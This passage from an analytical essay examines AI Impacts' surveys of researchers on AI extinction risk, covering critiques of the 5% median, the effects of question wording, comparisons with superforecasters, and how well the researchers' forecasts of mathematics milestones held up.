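The median of 5% can be read as a report of what researchers believe or as an estimate of how much danger humanity is in. Vague wording and non-response bias weaken it as a report of opinion, but these are ordinary problems for surveys. As an estimate of the danger, it also depends on whether the respondents can foresee something that has never happened. Scientific American noted that the headlines about the 2023 survey were all variations on researchers thinking there is a 5% chance that AI could wipe out humanity, and a reader can easily forget that this figure is an opinion.

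### Answers without an analysis

Dietterich, who declined to take the 2023 survey, doubts that most respondents "are performing a careful risk analysis" and points out that nobody asks them to back up their predictions. He is very likely right, since the whole survey took about 15 minutes and also covered the dates of AI milestones, so few people can have spent more than a minute or two on human extinction.

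He also objects that some questions require respondents to assume HLMI will be built, which not every researcher takes for granted. He says almost any result could then support alarming conclusions. This is a fair warning about the five-outcome question, but the extinction and loss-of-control questions don't require that assumption, and their medians were at least as high. Conditional questions are also legitimate. An engineer can estimate how many people would drown if a dam burst without believing that it will. But quoting the answer without its condition is misleading.

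Tim van Erven, a machine learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part in the survey and later regretted it. He told Scientific American that the survey encourages baseless speculation about extinction without specifying a mechanism, and that it doesn't make clear what the imagined AI could do or when. He thinks this vagueness is dangerous because it distracts from more urgent problems.

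A question about the total risk can't name one mechanism without excluding the others. Two people who both answer 5% may therefore be imagining quite different chains of events, and nobody can check either chain for an implausible step. In a separate question, AI Impacts did show some respondents one possible mechanism, summarising the computer scientist Stuart Russell's argument that a capable machine with a slightly wrong goal may do great damage in pursuing it, because "you get exactly what you ask for, not what you want". In 2023, 54% called this a very important problem or one of the most important in the field. AI Impacts didn't ask them how likely it was to end in catastrophe, so we still don't know the reasoning behind the probabilities.

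Grace concedes in the AI Impacts FAQ that the answers are probably not a reliable forecast, but thinks they are worth having. People have often assumed that nobody who works in AI is worried about existential risk. If that were true, the public would have a strong reason to relax, but the survey shows that it is false. This argument succeeds because it uses the figures only to show what researchers believe, which doesn't require their estimates to be accurate. In 2023, more than 1,500 researchers gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance.

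She also argues that guessing is unavoidable, because a government deciding whether to rush a technology or regulate it is already betting on the size of the benefits and harms. Grace would rather use trustworthy quantitative models, but when there are none, she often prefers the guesses of many fairly well-informed people to the unstated guesses of whoever is making the decision.

That is a good reason to listen to researchers, but we can't use it to work out how much a policy should change because they answered 5% and not 1%. Grace doesn't claim that we can. She recommends treating the numbers as rough estimates, and says that "urgent more dedicated analysis" is often a better response than acting on the exact figures. Dietterich disagrees with her about whether the survey is useful, but he wants a similar next step, which is funding for research that carefully assesses each risk and benefit.

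### The same answers a year later

AI Impacts ran a new survey in October 2023, with 2,778 respondents, which helps show whether the 2022 figures were a fluke. Grace and colleagues published the results in the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* two years later. Nearly everyone answered the five-outcome question and one of three questions about extinction or disempowerment, including a new one with a limit of 100 years. The table combines figures from the journal paper and AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023). All figures except the number of answers are percentages.

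| Question | Answers, 2023 | Median, 2022 | Median, 2023 | Mean, 2022 | Mean, 2023 | Gave at least 10%, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Extremely bad" outcome of HLMI | 2,704 | 5 | 5 | 14 | 9 | 38 |
| Extinction or disempowerment from AI advances | 1,321 | 5 | 5 | 15.7 | 16.2 | 47 |
| The same, from loss of control | 661 | 10 | 10 | 20.5 | 19.4 | 51 |
| The same as the second row, within 100 years | 655 | not asked | 5 | not asked | 14.4 | 41 |

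All three comparable medians were unchanged. In 2023, about 68% of respondents thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, but nearly half of these optimists still gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance. Most respondents (64%) gave some probability to both an extremely good and an extremely bad future.

AI Impacts ran the survey again in 2024. In July 2025, Grace told a forum user looking for newer surveys that the results "should be out soon" (AlexChalk (2025), in *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?*). AI Impacts does not appear to have published them as of early December 2026.

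The stability of the medians is good evidence that the survey measures something real about researchers' opinions, but not that those opinions are correct. Surveying more people reduces the random error in an average but not the error they share. The answers to the extinction question in 2023 had a standard deviation of 23 percentage points, so with 1,321 people the random error in the mean is typically about 23/√1321, or 0.6 points. But if researchers as a group overstate the danger by ten points, the mean will be about ten points too high no matter how many of them answer.

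Grace and colleagues point out that respondents disagree so widely that most of them must be far from the truth, but that the average of many poor guesses can still be fairly accurate. Averaging works well when people guess the weight of an ox, because some guess too high, others too low, and the errors largely cancel out. There is less reason to expect the errors to cancel here, since researchers read the same papers, hear the same arguments and have no experience of machines that outperform humans at everything.

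Superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of predicting world events, gave a very different answer. In a 2022 study by Ezra Karger and others, their median probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 0.38%, and the AI experts' median was about eight times as high. The superforecasters are better at forecasting in general and the experts know more about AI, and it isn't obvious which matters more for this question. The superforecasters also earned their reputation mostly by predicting events a few months or years away.

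If humanity survives, that won't show whether the risk was 5% or one in a million. The respondents' judgement therefore has to be tested indirectly, by seeing whether their answers stay consistent when the wording changes and whether they have been right about things that can be checked.

### How much the wording matters

The survey's best-known inconsistency is about dates. AI Impacts asked some respondents when HLMI, which covers every task, would be feasible, and others about the "full automation of labor", when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. An occupation is more or less a collection of tasks, so the dates should be close. But in 2023 the combined forecast gave a 50% chance of HLMI by 2047 and of full automation of labor by 2116, a gap of about 70 years. The gap was more than 60 years in the 2016 and 2022 surveys too.

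Grace and colleagues don't know why. Only the people asked about tasks were told to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Those asked about occupations first had to consider particular jobs, such as truck driver and surgeon, which may have reminded them of obstacles. In their earlier preprint, Grace and colleagues also suggest that people asked about occupations may have thought of physical work, or may have estimated when employers would adopt the machines, despite being told not to.

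The forecasts also depended on the question format. Half of the respondents gave the year by which HLMI would have a 50% chance of being feasible, and their answers put that date 17 years away. The other half gave the probability of HLMI by certain years, and their answers put the 50% date 34 years away.

Readers rarely learn of this uncertainty. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, found that people have reported the date for tasks far more widely than the date for occupations. When he combined the two questions and used medians instead of means, he got a 50% chance by 2073. He recommends giving a range, from a 20% chance by 2048 to an 80% chance by 2103, because a single year hides the uncertainty and disagreement.

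The medians for the risk questions were all 5% or 10%, which makes them look much more robust, but these questions are also much more alike, and all of them ask for a percentage. The means in the table are less consistent. In 2023 the mean was 9% for an "extremely bad" outcome but 16% for extinction or disempowerment, which one would expect to be only one kind of extremely bad outcome. The samples were far too large for chance to explain this difference.

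Some respondents may not regard disempowerment as extremely bad, or may expect it to come from AI that falls short of HLMI. The question format could also explain the difference. On the five-outcome question, anyone who puts 40% on the last outcome has to take it from the other four, whereas a question that asks for a single probability has no such constraint. Grace and colleagues call the answers mostly consistent, which is true of the medians, but the choice of question changed the mean by almost a factor of two.

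Karger and others found a much larger effect when they told one group about some rare events, such as the 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and asked for the probability of extinction in the form "1 in X". The group's answers were nearly six orders of magnitude lower than the answers people gave when asked in a different way. A drop of a full six orders of magnitude would turn 5% into 1 in 20 million. If AI researchers reacted like this, their 5% would reflect how the question was asked more than the risk from AI.

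Grace and colleagues, however, describe the people in that group as lay people with college degrees, and think that AI researchers may be less susceptible because of their expertise and quantitative training. But they allow that a similar effect might apply to their own respondents.

In the AI Impacts FAQ, Grace gives several reasons to doubt that the effect undermines the 5%. A person whose real guess is 0.0001%, and who feels obliged to enter a whole number, would naturally write 0 or 1, not 5. Many respondents also gave answers well above 5%. If those answers were sincere but the answers of 5% stood for something minuscule, hardly anyone would hold a view in between, which would be strange. She adds that, to her knowledge, researchers have observed the effect only once, and that even if it is real, the lower answers aren't necessarily better.

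Her last point is strong. Someone who has just read about lightning may answer with a tiny number simply because tiny numbers are on their mind. Her point about whole numbers is weaker. It shows that people didn't round a tiny probability up to 5%, but many may have had no definite probability in mind until the form asked for one, in which case the format could have influenced their answer a great deal.

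Grace also argues that if thinking about rare events lowered people's estimates, those who had thought most about advanced AI should give lower numbers, but they gave somewhat higher ones. This is some evidence, but people who are already worried are also more likely to think about the subject. The table that Grace cites is also hard to trust. It shows that 71% of those who had thought a lot gave an extremely bad outcome more than a 10% chance, while a different table in the same article shows a median of 5% for such people. The two tables can't both be right if they describe the same group.

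AI Impacts could test whether the question's format affects the answer by asking half of its next respondents for odds instead of percentages. Until someone does, the 5% is best treated as researchers' answer to one type of question.

### Checking the forecasts against mathematics

Respondents also predicted when AI would be able to do specific tasks, and some of those dates can now be compared with what happened. A task counted as feasible when one of the best-resourced labs could get AI to do it within a year if it chose to. Mathematics is a good test because it was among the tasks respondents expected to take longest.

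The easiest of the three mathematical milestones was to match "the best human entrants in the Putnam competition", a very difficult contest for university students. The 2023 respondents gave this at least a 50% chance within ten years. Another was to come up with theorems good enough for today's top journals and "routinely and autonomously prove" them. Grace and colleagues report that respondents gave this a 50% chance by 2045, 22 years away. The hardest, which AI Impacts added in 2023, was to pick a famous problem that mathematicians had long failed to solve, and solve it "without more input from humans". AI Impacts gave the Millennium Prize problems as an example. The 50% date for this milestone was 2050, 27 years away.

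The 2022 respondents gave similar answers to the first two questions. Those surveyed in 2016 gave even later dates, 2051 for the Putnam and 2066 for publishable theorems, according to Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly*.

AI reached the hardest milestone about 24 years early. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released solutions or partial progress on 372 mathematical problems. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *New Math from OpenAI* (2026) that the company had given its model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt, which is close to what the survey described. On the same day, as Scott Aaronson recounts in *The Mathocalypse* (2026), OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a famous open problem in theoretical computer science. An AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a Millennium Prize problem, followed in November. Because that proof was AI-assisted, it may not fit the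 survey's exact wording, but the October results are enough to meet the milestone.

The theorem milestone is harder to judge. AI can clearly prove results that top journals would publish, and has proved many. But people chose the problems in October, and the survey also required AI to generate the theorems. Even if that takes another five years, the 2045 date will have been well over a decade too late. The Putnam milestone has almost certainly passed too, since a model that can settle open research problems should have little trouble with a student contest. That forecast was off by less than ten years.

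Respondents also misjudged the order of events. Grace and colleagues note that respondents expected AI to write a bestselling novel 20 years before it could produce publishable theorems or solve a long-standing mathematical problem. The gap was not 20 years, whether or not today's models can write such a novel.

An event that happens before its 50% date doesn't necessarily show that the forecast was wrong, because half of such events should happen early. The forecast should be judged by how much probability the respondents gave to the event happening this soon. We can estimate this roughly by assuming that the chance of solving a long-standing problem was the same every year. A 50% date 27 years away then implies a probability of 1 − 2^(−3/27), or about 7%, for the first three years. So the respondents didn't rule out a solution this early, but it should have surprised them.

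The researchers may also have done worst on mathematics. In AI Impacts' *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 "Expert Survey on Progress in AI"*, Levermore (2023) checked the 2016 forecasts for narrow tasks. By his count, the respondents had expected AI to reach nine milestones by early 2023, and it had reached ten. Their Brier score, where lower is better, was 0.21. The score is the average squared difference between the probability given to an event and the outcome, which is 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it didn't.

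Levermore calls this a fairly good job, and shows that the score would have been worse if all the dates had been 1.5 times as far away or 1.5 times as close. But the respondents did only a little better than someone who answered 50% to everything, who would score 0.25. The score also predates most of the recent surprises. The 2022 respondents expected AI to need years to write a good high-school history essay, but ChatGPT and GPT-4 could do it within months.

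### What late dates imply about the danger

Researchers who underestimated AI's abilities did not necessarily underestimate its dangers too. The five-outcome question is about what happens if HLMI is built, whenever that may be, so a researcher could be wrong by 30 years about when HLMI will arrive and still be right about what it will do to humanity.

The date could still matter indirectly. If HLMI comes sooner than researchers expected, people will have less time to learn how to control it, which would make 5% too low. But AI that can solve famous problems in mathematics might also help people learn to control AI, which would make 5% too high. The errors about mathematics show that researchers as a group can be badly wrong about AI. That is a reason to trust their 5% less, but it doesn't show whether the right number is higher or lower.

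The respondents didn't consistently treat faster progress as more dangerous. Between 2022 and 2023, the 50% date for HLMI moved 13 years earlier, yet the median for extinction or disempowerment stayed the same and the mean for an extremely bad outcome fell. However, in 2023, respondents with undergraduate degrees from Asia expected HLMI about 11 years sooner than the others, and their median for extinction or disempowerment was 10%, compared with 5% for those who had studied in Europe or North America. But they were also more hopeful than the North American graduates, giving an extremely good outcome a median of 15% instead of 10%.
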